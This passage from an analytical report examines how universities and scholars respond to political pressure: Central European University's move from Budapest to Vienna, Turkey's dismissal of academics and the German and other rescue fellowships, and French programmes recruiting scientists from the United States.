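George Soros founded Central European University (CEU) in Budapest in 1991, a year before he promised his grants to Russian scientists. He wanted it to promote open societies in Central and Eastern Europe after communism. Its founder was rich, and unlike the Russian institutes of the 1990s, it was not short of money. It had about 1,500 students when Hungary changed its higher education law in 2017. Under the new law, CEU lost the right to admit students to most of its degrees, and from 2019 it moved its degree teaching to Vienna, more than 200 kilometres away.

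### A law with two conditions

CEU taught graduate students in English, mainly in the social sciences, the humanities and law. It had a charter from New York State, and an American agency accredited most of its degrees. CEU also had a Hungarian legal entity, Közép-európai Egyetem, which awarded Hungarian degrees. One of its pro-rectors told Science|Business in 2018 that only a fifth of its degree programmes had Hungarian accreditation. CEU did all its teaching in Budapest.

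Hungary adopted the new law on 4 April 2017 under an urgent procedure. *The conditions introduced by Hungary to enable foreign higher education institutions* (2020), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the later court case, describes the law's two conditions. A university from outside the European Economic Area could offer degree courses in Hungary only if Hungary had a treaty with the university's home country. Every foreign university also had to teach in its home country. CEU met neither condition. The government said it wanted to protect the quality of teaching, but many people saw the law as an attack on CEU and on Soros, whom Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had made into a national enemy.

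CEU spent 20 months trying to comply, arranging to teach in New York State with Bard College and having the courses certified by American authorities. It also needed a treaty between Hungary and New York State, which it could not conclude itself. The two governments had a draft by October 2017, and Helsingin Sanomat's *Me laitamme päämme hiekkaan* ("We are putting our heads in the sand", 2017) reported that it was on Orbán's desk. The Hungarian government never signed it. The article's title is how Eva Fodor, another pro-rector, described the mood at the start of that academic year.

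CEU was preparing to leave, or at least to spread its risk. Several countries had invited it, and the mayor of Vilnius, a former student, had offered his city. By March 2018 it was planning a site in Vienna to complement its home in Budapest, according to ANSA's *Austria* (2018). On 25 October its trustees authorised a larger move, to begin on 1 December if there was still no treaty. On 3 December CEU confirmed that new students on its American degrees would enrol in Vienna the following September. It could not wait longer because the law barred it from accepting new students after 1 January 2019, and applicants needed to know where they would study.

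### What made the move possible

CEU treated 2019–20 as a transition year. In autumn 2019, new students took intensive courses in Budapest and then went to Vienna, where about 300 of them began on 60 courses, according to Wiener Zeitung's *Die Verstoßenen*. Existing students stayed in Budapest to finish their degrees, and staff commuted between the two cities. CEU planned to have all its American-degree students and their teachers in Vienna from September 2020.

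CEU's president, Michael Ignatieff, put the cost of the move at €200 million up to 2025, according to *University targeted in Hungary opens in Vienna* (2019). Spread over six years and 1,500 students, that is about €22,000 per student per year. He made this forecast when CEU still expected to have a permanent campus by 2025, so the actual cost may be quite different. CEU could afford the move because of Soros, who announced in November 2019 that he was investing an additional €750 million in the university's mission, as Times Higher Education reported.

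CEU needed accreditation as well as money to award degrees in Austria. It already had American accreditation, and with its accreditor's approval it could offer the same degrees at a new location. By June 2022 it had Austrian accreditation too. This allowed it to add bachelor's programmes, which it had never offered in Budapest.

Vienna's city government and the Austrian federal government both wanted CEU. CEU rented a six-storey building for six years and had it renovated in a single summer, which would have been much harder for a university with chemistry laboratories. It also had time to prepare, because the law passed 21 months before the ban on new students took effect and 29 months before the first term in Vienna. The scholars whom the Nazi government dismissed in 1933 had far less warning.

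### Who moved

CEU had about 1,500 students before the move, and in November 2026 it had just over 1,400, from 103 countries. The totals are not quite comparable because the earlier students were all graduate students, so the number of graduate students has probably fallen by more than 100.

In Inside Higher Ed's *Trump Following Orbán’s Playbook, Says President of Ousted U* (2025), Ignatieff's successor, Shalini Randeria, said that CEU had lost no faculty in the move and that recruitment and admissions had not fallen. She said it had also won competitive research grants, including some from the Austrian Science Fund for joint projects with other institutions. These are a president's claims about her own university, but Fodor had also reported steady student numbers in 2019, and outside reviewers assessed the grant applications. If Randeria is right about the faculty, CEU kept its teams together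 far better than the German departments whose members found posts one by one in the 1930s.

The university kept its faculty, but moving was not easy for them. Fodor had two small children. Many of her colleagues had contracts with the Hungarian part of the university, and she called their commuting "a logistical nightmare". Liviu Matei, a professor of higher education, had lived in Hungary for twenty years and had a Hungarian wife. Fodor had an extra reason to go because the government had banned her subject, gender studies, in October 2018.

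### What stayed in Budapest

In November 2026, 312 of CEU's 788 employees worked in Budapest, although all the degree teaching was in Vienna. Most of the 312 were administrators, according to UA.News' *CEU considers expanding programs in Budapest*, which reports on an interview CEU's interim rector, Carsten Schneider, gave to the Guardian.

Most of the printed books stayed too. Portfolio's *CEU moves 35,000 books to Vienna from Budapest* (2020) gives the size of the library as 190,533 printed books and 177,410 e-books, so fewer than one in five of the printed books moved that summer. CEU also kept the Blinken Open Society Archives, the Institute for Advanced Study and the summer school in Budapest, and opened a research centre there, the CEU Democracy Institute. From there CEU ran "invisible universities", non-degree programmes for people from Ukraine, Belarus, Georgia and the western Balkans.

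CEU stopped admitting students to its Hungarian degrees, the last students were due to graduate in July 2024, and the trustees decided to close the Hungarian legal entity, according to Daily News Hungary's *CEU to close its door for good in Budapest*. Alumni feared that the research units in Budapest would close next, and campaigned against a plan to "decouple" Budapest from the university, which would have left those units without the protection of belonging to a university registered in the EU. The campaigners reported that CEU had dropped the plan (CEU Alumni Petitioner, 2024, *CEU to maintain its presence in Budapest*).

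Hungary's loss is harder to measure. In 2017 tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Budapest against the law, and Soros said that CEU felt morally obliged to keep a presence there because students and professors from other universities had led the protests. Research seminars can continue in Budapest without degree students, but a young Hungarian who wants a CEU master's degree now has to move to Vienna, and the alumni say that rising costs make this difficult for poorer students. Academics at Hungarian state universities also had less protection than those at CEU. The Orbán government transferred control of state universities to foundations aligned with it, and these universities had no American charter under which they could move abroad.

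### Why the court victory came too late

While CEU was preparing to leave, opposition members of parliament challenged the law in Hungary's Constitutional Court. The court set up a working group and then, a year later, suspended the case to wait for the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to Infostart's *Kormányváltás ide vagy oda, nem költözik vissza Budapestre a CEU* (2026). The European Commission had brought its own case against Hungary there (C-66/18).

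The court ruled against Hungary on both conditions on 6 October 2020. It objected to the treaty requirement because only the Hungarian authorities could decide whether a university met it. It objected to the requirement to teach at home because this did not show how good a university's teaching in Hungary was, and so could not serve the government's stated purpose. The court found that both conditions broke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Hungary's commitments under world trade rules not to put foreign universities at a disadvantage.

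The court also held that academic freedom covers a university's autonomy as well as a scholar's right to speak and publish, so a government can violate it by depriving a university of the infrastructure it needs for teaching and research. This gives universities in the EU a stronger legal argument than they had in 2017.

But the ruling came 21 months after the ban on new students took effect, and a few weeks after CEU had planned to complete its move. The trustees had chosen Vienna as the university's permanent home that spring. The judgment obliged Hungary to change the law, but if Hungary had refused, the Commission would have needed to bring a second case to seek fines. Weeks before the ruling, Ignatieff had called the EU "useless" at defending academic freedom in Hungary.

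Randeria explained why a university cannot simply wait for a court to rule. Master's students enroll for two years and doctoral students for five or six, so a university cannot honestly recruit them if it might become illegal before they graduate. Professors are reluctant to accept jobs under the same uncertainty. The uncertainty therefore causes much of the harm, even if the university eventually wins its case.

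Hungary later amended the law, and some alumni argued that CEU should then have gone back. But the same government was still in power, which weakens their case. As late as 2025, Orbán's party was proposing a law against organisations with foreign funding, which Randeria feared it could use against the Democracy Institute. If CEU had returned because of the judgment, it would have depended on that government not finding another way to act against it.

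### One donor and no permanent campus

CEU has found it harder to settle in Vienna than to move there. In June 2020, after nearly three years of talks, CEU and the city agreed to convert part of the Otto Wagner Areal, a historic hospital complex, where CEU expected to open in 2025. They abandoned the plan in June 2022. Central European University and City of Vienna (2022) said the changes CEU needed would not have done justice to the architecture. Investor.bg's *Подкрепен от Сорос университет приключва с Унгария, отваря кампус във Виена*, relaying a Bloomberg report, attributes the failure to rising costs.

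CEU then chose a site near Vienna's main railway station and planned to move in by the end of 2028. According to the alumni campaigners, Soros's Open Society Foundations announced in June 2024 that they would not pay for the building, and CEU gave up the site that November. But in the same month the foundations promised to keep funding the university "through 2032 and beyond".

CEU's *Position Specification*, its advertisement for a new rector in 2026, mentions "necessary restructuring" and "financial challenges". CEU wants a rector who can find new sources of revenue and plan the university's finances with the foundations. The document gives no figures, so it is unclear how serious the problem is. Ignatieff, who has left CEU, has said that running a university funded exclusively by a billionaire is "not easy".

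### After Orbán's defeat

On 12 April 2026 Orbán lost the Hungarian election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which had promised to restore academic freedom. Schneider said the next day that degree teaching would stay in Vienna. He argued in Times Higher Education's *University exiled by Orbán to remain abroad after election defeat* (2026) that "you cannot move a university twice" and pointed out that Orbán might win again.

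The first practical change, a small one, came on 28 April, when Hungary's education authority recognised CEU's Budapest unit as a research site, a status CEU had applied for in 2024. CEU can now invite researchers from outside Europe for long stays, according to Origo's *Ismét Budapesten oktathat a CEU* (2026). In June the director of the archives, István Rév, said that CEU would offer degrees in both cities. The Democracy Institute denied this within a day, according to Nagy's *Megkérdeztük a CEU-t, egyelőre nincs tervben, hogy az egyetem visszatérjen Budapestre* (2026).

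By November Schneider was more open to the idea. He told the Guardian that CEU might expand its programmes in Budapest if the government showed goodwill, the money came from elsewhere and students did not have to travel between the cities for their courses. He ruled out a full return. Formal talks had not begun, and the decision is up to a board of 13 that includes Soros and his son Alexander. Even after a change of government, Hungary may recover only part of the teaching it lost.

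### Could other universities do the same?

CEU shows that a university can move to another country and still attract almost as many students as before. By its own account, it also kept all of its faculty. But it was unusually easy to move. It was small and taught in English, it needed little equipment, its students came from all over the world, and one donor could pay for everything. Hungary let its staff leave, and Vienna was close enough for them to commute while both campuses were operating. A state university with 30,000 students and teaching hospitals, funded by the government attacking it, would have almost none of these advantages.

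We cannot tell from a single case which advantages were essential, but comparing CEU's own programmes gives some evidence about accreditation. The American and Hungarian degrees shared a donor, a city and many teachers, yet the American degrees continued in Vienna while the Hungarian ones closed. This is not a clean test, because CEU chose to stop admitting students to the Hungarian programmes. Still, a university with only Hungarian accreditation would have needed a new right to award degrees before it could enrol anyone abroad, and CEU had barely enough time even without that step.

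Wealth probably mattered more for moving quickly and at full size than for keeping the scholars together. A poorer university might have moved one department, or used schemes that place single scholars to find its professors posts elsewhere, though this would have scattered the teams and left many students without a degree programme. Moving did not free CEU from politics. Austria's far-right Freedom Party called the university dispensable in 2019, and by 2024 the alumni were worried about the party's rise.

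## What can rescue schemes do for purged scholars today?

Hungary let CEU's professors commute to Vienna. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey dismissed thousands of academics and cancelled their passports in the same decrees, so they could not use most of the help available abroad.

### The petition and the decrees

The pressure on Turkish academics began before the coup attempt. On 11 January 2016, Academics for Peace published a petition with 1,128 signatures against the government's military operations in Kurdish cities. President Erdoğan accused the signatories of making propaganda for a terrorist organisation. More people then signed, and Academics for Peace's *Report of the current situation* (2016) gives a total of 2,212. Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that by mid-March a court had jailed three signatories, and universities had dismissed at least 30 others and suspended 27.

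The state of emergency after the coup attempt let the Turkish government dismiss public employees by decree. A decree of 1 September 2016 removed 2,346 academics. *Turkey*, an account from the time, says they could not appeal, would lose their passports and could never work in the public sector again. The government also closed 15 private universities.

Human Rights Watch's *Turkey Government Targeting Academics* (2018) counts more than 5,800 academics dismissed from public universities by decree. Sixteen months earlier, Public Seminar's *Turkey dismisses another 786 people from universities in post coup crackdown* (2017) gave a total of 6,986. The higher figure covers academics who lost their jobs "across the country", so it may include staff of the private universities that were closed.

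Only 406 of those dismissed by decree, about 7% of the Human Rights Watch total, had signed the petition. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s Academics for Peace renews calls for reinstatement a decade after dismissals* reports that 549 signatories lost their posts, including those whom universities pushed out without a decree. The government accused many of the dismissed academics who had not signed of belonging to the movement of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, which it blamed for the coup attempt. Most of what follows about court cases concerns the signatories, because they had supporters abroad and an organisation that kept records, but the others may well have fared worse.

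### Acquitted but not reinstated

Prosecutors charged hundreds of signatories with terrorist propaganda. In July 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that convicting them had violated their freedom of expression. Within a year, courts had finished 622 of the 822 cases, all with acquittals, according to a Human Rights Foundation of Turkey report summarised by Dusun Think.

An acquittal did not restore anyone's job. Dismissed academics had to apply to a special commission, which the government set up in January 2017. Alan, in *Turkey's state of emergency commission dismisses 4 peace academics' applications*, reports that four signatories waited about five years for the commission to reject them. They could then go to the administrative courts, where Bianet's *'Academics for Peace'* counted these results almost a decade after the petition:

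| Court | For reinstatement | Against | No final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative courts | 170 | 184 | 31 unknown |
| Regional administrative courts | 91 | 99 | 164 pending |
| Council of State | 4 | 3 | 178 pending, 5 sent back |

The scholars won 48% of the known rulings in the lowest courts, but only four reinstatements had become final, about 1% of the 406. Universities took some scholars back and later dismissed them again. The Constitutional Court, which had protected the signatories from prison, reviewed three of the rejections and upheld all three.

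CEU's court victory came too late, and these cases have taken much longer. A Turkish scholar who was 35 when the government dismissed her could be 45 before she gets a final judgment. By then she will have missed the years when most academics establish themselves, and her doctoral students will have found another supervisor or given up.

### Why a cancelled passport defeats a fellowship

A fellowship abroad cannot help a scholar who is unable to leave home. The Humboldt Foundation and the German Foreign Office launched Germany's main rescue scheme, the Philipp Schwartz Initiative, in 2015 and named it after the pathologist who founded the Notgemeinschaft in 1933. The scheme's funding rules, the Humboldt Foundation's *Verwendungsbestimmungen* (2025), require fellows to do their research in Germany and normally to be present at their host institution. If a scholar cannot leave in time, the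 host can ask to postpone the start, but usually by no more than 12 months. Some Turkish scholars waited far longer for a passport. Even after the acquittals began, signatories were still calling for the government to return confiscated passports, according to the National Academies' *Hundreds of Turkish Academics Acquitted following Constitutional Court Decision*.

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars but let them emigrate until 1941. The Turkish decrees barred scholars from working at public universities in Turkey and from taking jobs abroad. In the break-even test, r for a fellowship abroad is zero for anyone who cannot travel, however generous the grant. Ukraine's wartime ban on men leaving the country had the same effect on male scholars there.

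Some of the dismissed scholars organised their own teaching. They founded "solidarity academies", first in Kocaeli, near Istanbul, and then in other cities, which held seminars and public lectures outside the universities. Others set up Off-University, a Germany-based organisation that runs online courses, so that scholars without passports could still teach students abroad. The Human Rights Foundation of Turkey also has an academy, which produced the report on the signatories' trials.

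These projects kept colleagues in contact and gave them an audience, which a fellowship for one person in Munich does not do. But the solidarity academies had no legal right to award degrees and no state funding. A borrowed room is enough for a historian's seminar, but not for a dismissed chemist who needs a laboratory. Foreign donors could have paid many more scholars to stay and work in Turkey, as Soros did in Russia. This would have been riskier than in Russia, because the Russian government had agreed to the foreign programmes, while Turkish prosecutors were already accusing the scholars of terrorism.

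### How the schemes work now

Two of today's schemes grew out of the committees of the 1930s. Britain's Council for At-Risk Academics (Cara) succeeded Beveridge's council, and the Scholar Rescue Fund belongs to the Institute of International Education in New York, which Duggan directed. Cara shares the cost of its fellowships with British universities. The Scholar Rescue Fund has typically offered up to $25,000 for a year and asked the host to match it, much as the Rockefeller Foundation paid half a scholar's salary. France's PAUSE programme, started in 2017, also pays part of the cost and leaves the host to find the rest.

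Scholars at Risk, a network of universities based at New York University, mainly finds hosts for scholars and helps funders judge how much danger an applicant is in. In July 2022, the European Commission created MSCA4Ukraine, the EU's first fellowship programme for Ukrainian researchers at risk. Scholars at Risk Europe, the European University Association and the Humboldt Foundation run it as a consortium, according to the foundation's *Free science* (2025). The schemes therefore overlap, as the committees of the 1930s did.

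The German scheme publishes the most detail about its grants. A fellow gets €3,000 a month for up to 24 months, plus €100 a month for travel, and the host institution gets €20,000 to help with integration. The basic cost of a full fellowship is therefore

24 × (€3,000 + €100) + €20,000 = €94,400

before health insurance and allowances for a partner and children. A third year is possible, but the foundation pays for only half of it and the host must find the other half.

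Scholars cannot apply to the initiative themselves. A German institution applies on behalf of a particular scholar, names a mentor and provides evidence of the threat, such as an assessment by Cara or Scholars at Risk. The foundation selects for scientific excellence in its other programmes, whereas this one is meant for people in danger. But hosts choose whom to nominate, and they have reasons to prefer the most employable scholars. Ulrike Freitag, who directs a Berlin research centre that regularly hosts fellows, says that candidates had to fit the centre's research and have a realistic chance of a career in Germany (Lessing, in *Focus on academic freedom*). These criteria make sense for the host and probably for the scholar, but they mean that someone in great danger can fail to reach the selection committee because they have an unfashionable subject or no contacts in Germany.

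By December 2025 the scheme had supported 674 scholars at 147 institutions. They had 638 academic hosts and mentors, of whom only 65 mentored more than one fellow, so most fellows arrived in a new research group without their old colleagues. Exceptions include the Venezuelan biochemist Jeff Wilkesmann and his wife, also a biochemist, who both received fellowships and moved to Mannheim together.

According to the Humboldt Foundation's *Dossier Academic Freedom and Philipp Schwartz Initiative*, about 32% of the 674 fellows came from Turkey, which works out at 213 people. Even if the Turkish government had dismissed all of them by decree, they would be less than 4% of the 5,800. Other schemes and ordinary job offers also helped people leave, but the German scheme was one of the largest and reached only a small share of the purged scholars.

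### What happens when the fellowship ends

Lessing reports that 55% of the scheme's former fellows have found a job or follow-up funding, most of them in German science and the rest abroad or outside academia. The figure comes from the foundation's own magazine and does not separate professors from people on another short grant. If "most" means more than half, between 28% and 55% of all former fellows remained in German science, at least for a time. Some of those who went abroad presumably stayed in research too, but the total in research cannot exceed 55% unless some former fellows are doing research without a job or funding.

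At that rate, the foundation spends about €172,000 (€94,400 / 0.55) for each fellow who finds a job or further funding. If Turkish fellows did as well as the average, about 117 of them found one or the other, equal to 2% of the academics the government dismissed by decree. The scheme caused only some of these outcomes, since a few fellows would have found work abroad without it. But scholars whom the state had banned from every public university at home would often have had no research job without the scheme.

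The only outside evaluation of the scheme came too early to measure careers. In 2019, the Viennese agency Technopolis surveyed fellows, mentors and project leaders from the first four selection rounds. The Humboldt Foundation's *Evaluation of the Philipp Schwartz Initiative* summarises the agency's conclusion that the scheme had largely met its goals of building support structures at German institutions, integrating the fellows, raising awareness and establishing the foundation in the field. The last of the four rounds was in August 2018, so many fellows still had a year or more of funding left when surveyed. The evaluation is good evidence that threatened scholars could resume research in Germany, but much weaker evidence on whether they could continue it.

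The survey helps explain why two years can be too short. Of the 162 fellows in those rounds, about 100 answered. Three quarters had brought at least one child, and about a quarter had made a dangerous journey. More than 70% thought the scientific level was higher at their German host than at home, so they had to catch up while dealing with residence permits, housing and schools. Among the Turkish respondents, 79% said that political tensions from home had followed them to Germany. Mentors put in a lot of their own time, and about 90% would consider mentoring again.

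Many fellows also complained about being paid by stipend, because their German colleagues had employment contracts. Stipends are exempt from compulsory social insurance, so they do not count towards a state pension or unemployment benefit. Technopolis recommended changing this, and the foundation introduced a version of the fellowship with a contract, but has since suspended it until further notice. A likely reason is that contracts cost more, because the employer has to pay insurance contributions.

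Few fellows have gone home. The foundation had hoped more would, but conditions in their countries are still too bad. Rana Alsalim, a Syrian pharmaceutical chemist who came to Berlin in 2017, hoped to return after the Assad regime fell. But her Syrian university made her redundant, and she suspects this is because she belongs to the Alawite minority. She now works in industry in Germany and wants a permanent job there.

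### Do short grants only postpone the loss of a career?

Critics argue that short fellowships delay the end of a career by two years at considerable expense. Germany has few permanent academic posts, and Freitag calls getting one after the fellowship "a major challenge". A scholar who starts applying for jobs as soon as she arrives has less time for the research that would get her hired.

A strong defence of the schemes is that a fellowship's first purpose is to get people out of danger. Under the German rules, it should bring researchers and their families to safety and let them reorient themselves professionally. By this standard, a scholar who spends two years in Leipzig and then becomes a data analyst is a success. She is alive, out of prison and earning a living, although she no longer adds to scientific capacity.

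Limited money is also a reason to prefer short grants, at least by the foundation's own measure. If 55% of two-year fellowships lead to a job or more funding, two of them produce 1.1 successes on average. One four-year fellowship costs nearly as much and can produce at most one. The two shorter fellowships could also bring two families to safety instead of one.

The result can change if the goal is a lasting research post. Suppose that only a quarter of two-year fellows ever get one (an invented figure). Two such fellowships then produce 0.5 lasting posts on average, so one four-year fellowship is better if it raises the chance above one half. It is unclear whether it would. Wilkesmann's fellowship ended in 2019, and he worked in science management before he got a permanent professorship in 2024. More years of support might have kept him in research throughout, but he got the professorship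 without them. A count of former fellows made in 2020 would have missed his success.

A reasonable compromise is to give everyone two years and extend the grants of those who are close to a permanent post. The German scheme does something similar in its third year, when the host must find half the money and will probably do so only for a scholar it wants to keep. But a poor department may want to keep someone and be unable to pay.

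Longer grants would not repair the damage in Turkey, because much of the harm probably falls on students, as in Germany after 1933. A fellowship in Berlin helps the students a dismissed professor left behind in Ankara only if she returns or teaches them online.

### More crises and few places

Turkish scholars made up about 58% of the fellows in the German scheme's first four rounds but only about 23% of those selected since. Crises in Afghanistan, Ukraine and Iran brought new groups of applicants. The Foreign Office and private foundations paid for special programmes in response, so the new applicants did not simply take places from Turkish scholars. In March 2022, for example, the Gerda Henkel Foundation and Stiftung Mercator helped fund fellowships for Ukrainians.

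The number of regular places has not kept up with this wider need. The first four rounds selected about 40 fellows each on average. The foundation expected to award up to 35 fellowships in the round with an application deadline of 21 August 2026, according to UkraiNet (2026). At the basic rate, these would cost about €3.3 million. The foundation planned to announce the results at the end of November and start payments in January 2027, so a scholar in danger at the deadline would have to wait more than four months for the money.

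The Foreign Office has funded the scheme permanently since 2018, which makes it more secure than programmes that must renew their funding every few years, but the foundation pays only if the federal budget provides the money. Private donors supplement government funding and could not easily replace it. The American Mellon Foundation, for example, gave $3 million between 2017 and 2025, less than the cost of one 35-person round.

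Robert Quinn, the director of Scholars at Risk, told Lessing that Europe now does much more than the United States to protect threatened researchers. For most of the period since 1933, American universities and foundations were among the main places such scholars could turn to. If American scientists seek refuge too, they will compete for European posts with Turkish, Afghan and Ukrainian scholars, and many of the Americans will have stronger publication records and better contacts.

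## Do scientists invited by a foreign government stay?

France tried to recruit climate scientists from the United States in 2017, when few of them had lost their jobs. On 1 June that year President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, and within hours President Emmanuel Macron invited American researchers to find "a second homeland" in France. His programme, Make Our Planet Great Again, paid scientists to work in French laboratories for three to five years. Unlike in the German rescue scheme, applicants did not have to show that they were in danger. Scientists were selected for their research on climate, the environment or energy, and most of those selected could have stayed where they were.

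### How the grants worked

The French government received more than 5,000 messages, including 1,822 formal applications, according to ANR's *Make our planet great again* (2017), a press release from the national research agency. Of these applications, 1,123 came from people living in the United States. But many applicants were students or wanted only a short visit, so the total is a poor measure of how many established scientists would have moved.

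Far fewer people applied for the long-term grants. The environmental news site Mongabay counted 255 submissions in 2017, and ANR (2019) reported 85 more in the last round, for a total of 340. *Multidisciplinary science funding is more than ever a planetary priority* (Richards, Ervens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the programme by the scientists it funded, gives the same total. France funded 40 of these projects, or about 12%.

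Macron announced the first 18 winners on 11 December 2017. Thirteen came from American institutions, five of them in Colorado. Two had worked at the same federal laboratory in Boulder, which expected their departures to be "a significant loss" to the local research community, according to NOAA's *Make Our Planet Great Again selections* (2018). Germany joined the programme for the second round in 2018 and funded 13 projects of its own from 287 applications.

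The French government set aside €30 million and the German government €15 million, Mongabay reported. French host institutions had to match the government's money, so the planned cost in France was

2 × €30 million = €60 million

and the total for both countries was about €75 million, not counting anything the German hosts contributed. For 40 French projects this comes to €1.5 million each. That is also the most a single grant could be worth, according to Offord, in *France Announces Winners of “Make Our Planet Great Again” Grants*. Some grants were smaller, since HuffPost gave the minimum in the second round as $600,000, so France probably spent less than planned.

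### Who moved?

Sources disagree about the number of winners. The French government announced 18, then 14, then 12, for a total of 44. The research agency gave the total as 42 in 2019, and *Shaping Transatlantic Climate Research Collaboration* (2022), from the French embassy in the United States, gives 43, including 21 from the United States. Richards and colleagues count 40 French projects. None of these sources explains the differences, but a few withdrawals would account for them. Joost de Gouw, one of the two Boulder scientists, is not on the embassy's list of North American winners and did not co-write the 2026 review, so he probably never took up his grant.

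Some of the scientists who applied from the United States were not American. Of the 255 early submissions, 55% came from people working in the United States and 45% from Americans. Applicants had to have lived outside France and Germany for at least two years, so French and German scientists abroad could use the grants to go home.

The winners' official origins can be misleading. Harvey (2020) interviewed three winners for *What now for scientists who fled U.S. because of Trump?*, and none was an American who gave up a job in the United States because of Trump. Thomas Lauvaux was a Frenchman who had spent ten years in the United States. Philip Schulz was a German whose postdoctoral post in Colorado was ending. Camille Parmesan, an ecologist, was American, and the French government listed her under the University of Texas. But she had moved to the University of Plymouth in England before the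 2016 election, and Brexit was one of her reasons for leaving England.

### Where the winners are now

The table covers all 13 first-round winners from American institutions and two prominent second-round winners. Parmesan and Schulz had permanent posts at the French National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS) by December 2020. The other entries in the last column are the affiliations the scientists gave in the 2026 review.

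| Scientist | Before the grant | Latest post or affiliation found |
|---|---|---|
| Camille Parmesan | Texas and Plymouth | Permanent CNRS post; also University of Texas |
| Philip Schulz | National Renewable Energy Laboratory | Permanent CNRS post |
| Thomas Lauvaux | Penn State | Climate laboratory near Paris |
| Barbara Ervens | NOAA, Boulder | University of Clermont Auvergne |
| Julien Boucharel | University of Hawaii | Oceanography laboratory, Toulouse |
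| Louis Derry | Cornell | Institut de Physique du Globe, Paris |
| Delphine Renard | UC Santa Barbara | CNRS, Montpellier |
| Núria Teixidó | Stanford | Marine laboratories in Villefranche-sur-Mer and Ischia, Italy |
| Venkatramani Balaji | Princeton | Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace, Paris, and Schmidt Futures, New York |
| Christopher Cantrell | University of Colorado | Air-quality laboratory, Créteil, and University of Colorado |
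| Alessandra Giannini | Columbia | École normale supérieure, Paris, and an environmental studies department in New York |
| Ben Sanderson | National Center for Atmospheric Research, Boulder | CICERO, Oslo |
| Joost de Gouw | University of Colorado | None found |
| James Clark (2018 round) | Duke | INRAE, Grenoble, and Duke |
| Alexey Fedorov (2018 round) | Yale | Sorbonne, Paris, and Yale |

One of the 13 first-round winners cannot be traced. Of the other 12, 11 (92%) still list a French laboratory. But three of them, Balaji, Cantrell and Giannini, also list an American institution, and there is no evidence that they have permanent posts in France. If those three are not counted as having stayed, the share falls to 8 of 12, or two thirds. Only Sanderson has clearly left. He had planned to stay in Toulouse for five years, according to VICE News' *Climate scientists are leaving the U.S. to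 “Make Our Planet Great Again”* (2018).

Even two thirds may be too high, because scientists often list the laboratory where they did the work. But in the review, Frédéric Bouchard and Philippe Lucas-Picher, who had come from Canada, list only universities in Quebec.

Some winners moved only part of their work. For example, researchers at both Duke and Grenoble ran Clark's project on forests. This adds a foreign partner without closing an American research group, so the home country loses less than it would if the scientist emigrated. It also gives the scientist somewhere to go if conditions at home get worse.

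Richards and colleagues write that all the winners but one got permanent academic posts during the programme. They regard this as a success because the grants offered no route to permanent employment. They do not say how many of the posts were in France, and Sanderson's career shows that some were elsewhere. This is still a far better result than that of the Philipp Schwartz Initiative, where 55% of former fellows found any job or further funding. The difference is not surprising, because the French programme picked scientists with strong records who had never been banned from working, and gave them several times as much money.

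### What did the programme preserve?

The first Trump administration proposed deep cuts to climate research, but Congress ignored many of them, so most of the winners could probably have kept working in the United States. Ashley Ballantyne, an ecologist at the University of Montana who won a grant in a later round, told Mongabay that he felt pulled by the opportunity and not pushed out. Matthew Shupe, an atmospheric scientist in Colorado who stayed, said he would try presenting his climate research as weather research before considering a move abroad.

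The shock removed little capacity, so L in the break-even test was small. It was not zero, because the administration laid off or relocated some agency scientists. Lauvaux said that grant applications mentioning climate change were "very likely to get chopped". But the programme mainly moved capacity to France and saved little that would otherwise have disappeared.

Inviting scientists from abroad costs far more per paper than giving emergency grants. Richards and colleagues found 752 papers from the French and German projects in a major database, so the planned budgets come to about €100,000 per paper, and the winners would have written many of those papers anyway. Ganguli estimated that Soros's emergency grants in Russia cost about $100 for each additional paper. The comparison is unfair to the French programme, because it paid for whole research groups in a rich country, while Soros only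 topped up the incomes of scientists who already had laboratories. Still, the same money supports much more research when scientists are about to leave research for lack of a few hundred dollars.

The programme became more valuable after Trump returned to office in 2025, when his administration froze climate funding and pressed scientists to leave agencies such as NOAA. Ervens had already moved from NOAA to Clermont-Ferrand. Although nobody had designed the grants for this purpose, they protected the scientists who stayed in France from a political shock about seven years later.

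### Did the money bypass French researchers?

The programme caused unease among researchers in France. While the government was still choosing the winners, Damien Adam, a member of parliament from Normandy, raised their concerns with the research minister in a written question, *Candidature des chercheurs étrangers dans le domaine climatique*. The researchers had grounds for complaint. The residence rule barred a young scientist on a temporary contract in Rouen from applying but let a French colleague in Pennsylvania compete for up to €1.5 million. French institutions also had to find half the money, perhaps from budgets that would otherwise have paid for local staff.

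One reply is that the government's half was extra money. The French ambassador in Washington called it "exceptional resources", which suggests that it did not come out of ordinary research grants, but this does not answer the complaint about the hosts' half. A better reply is that the grants also paid for doctoral students and junior researchers, whom the winners could recruit in France. Going by the German and American evidence from the 1930s, training these people may be the most lasting benefit of bringing in a senior scientist. But France could also have trained them by giving the same grants to scientists who already lived there, so the case for the programme depends on the winners being better than the French researchers it excluded.

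### The invitations since 2025

European governments and universities started recruiting again soon after Trump returned to office, and this time more American scientists had lost jobs or grants. Kartik Sheth, an astrophysicist whom NASA had dismissed from a senior post, accepted a three-year position at Aix-Marseille University, according to *41 chercheurs américains vont s'installer en France*.

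Aix-Marseille University opened its Safe Place for Science programme on 7 March 2025 with a budget of €15 million. By the deadline it had received 298 applications, 135 of them from US citizens, for about 20 posts worth €600,000 to €800,000 each over three years (TRT World's *US 'refugee scientists' fleeing Trump cuts set to land in France soon*). El País' *Bienvenidos, científicos americanos* (2026) reports that another 600 applications arrived late, but the university's president, Éric Berton, gives 600 as the total.

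Arrivals took longer. The university presented its first eight recruits in late June 2025, while they were still in the process of joining (Goury-Laffont, *The first American 'scientific refugees' arrive in France*, 2025). By January 2026, Berton counted 31 researchers. The university paid for 20 of them, and a new national programme, Choose France for Science, paid for the other 11 (French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, *First international researchers hosted at Aix-Marseille University*, 2026).

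Macron launched Choose France for Science in spring 2025 with €100 million. By 19 January 2026 people had started more than 2,000 applications but submitted only 119, and the jury had accepted 46. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Choose France for science* (2026) shows that 41 of the 46 scientists came from American institutions, including eight from Columbia University. Campus France's *Choose France for Science* (2026) reports that 19 of the 46 were American and 13 were French. At least 22 of the 41 from American institutions were therefore not American, and many of them were again Europeans moving closer to home. In February 2026 some of the 46 had yet to take up their posts.

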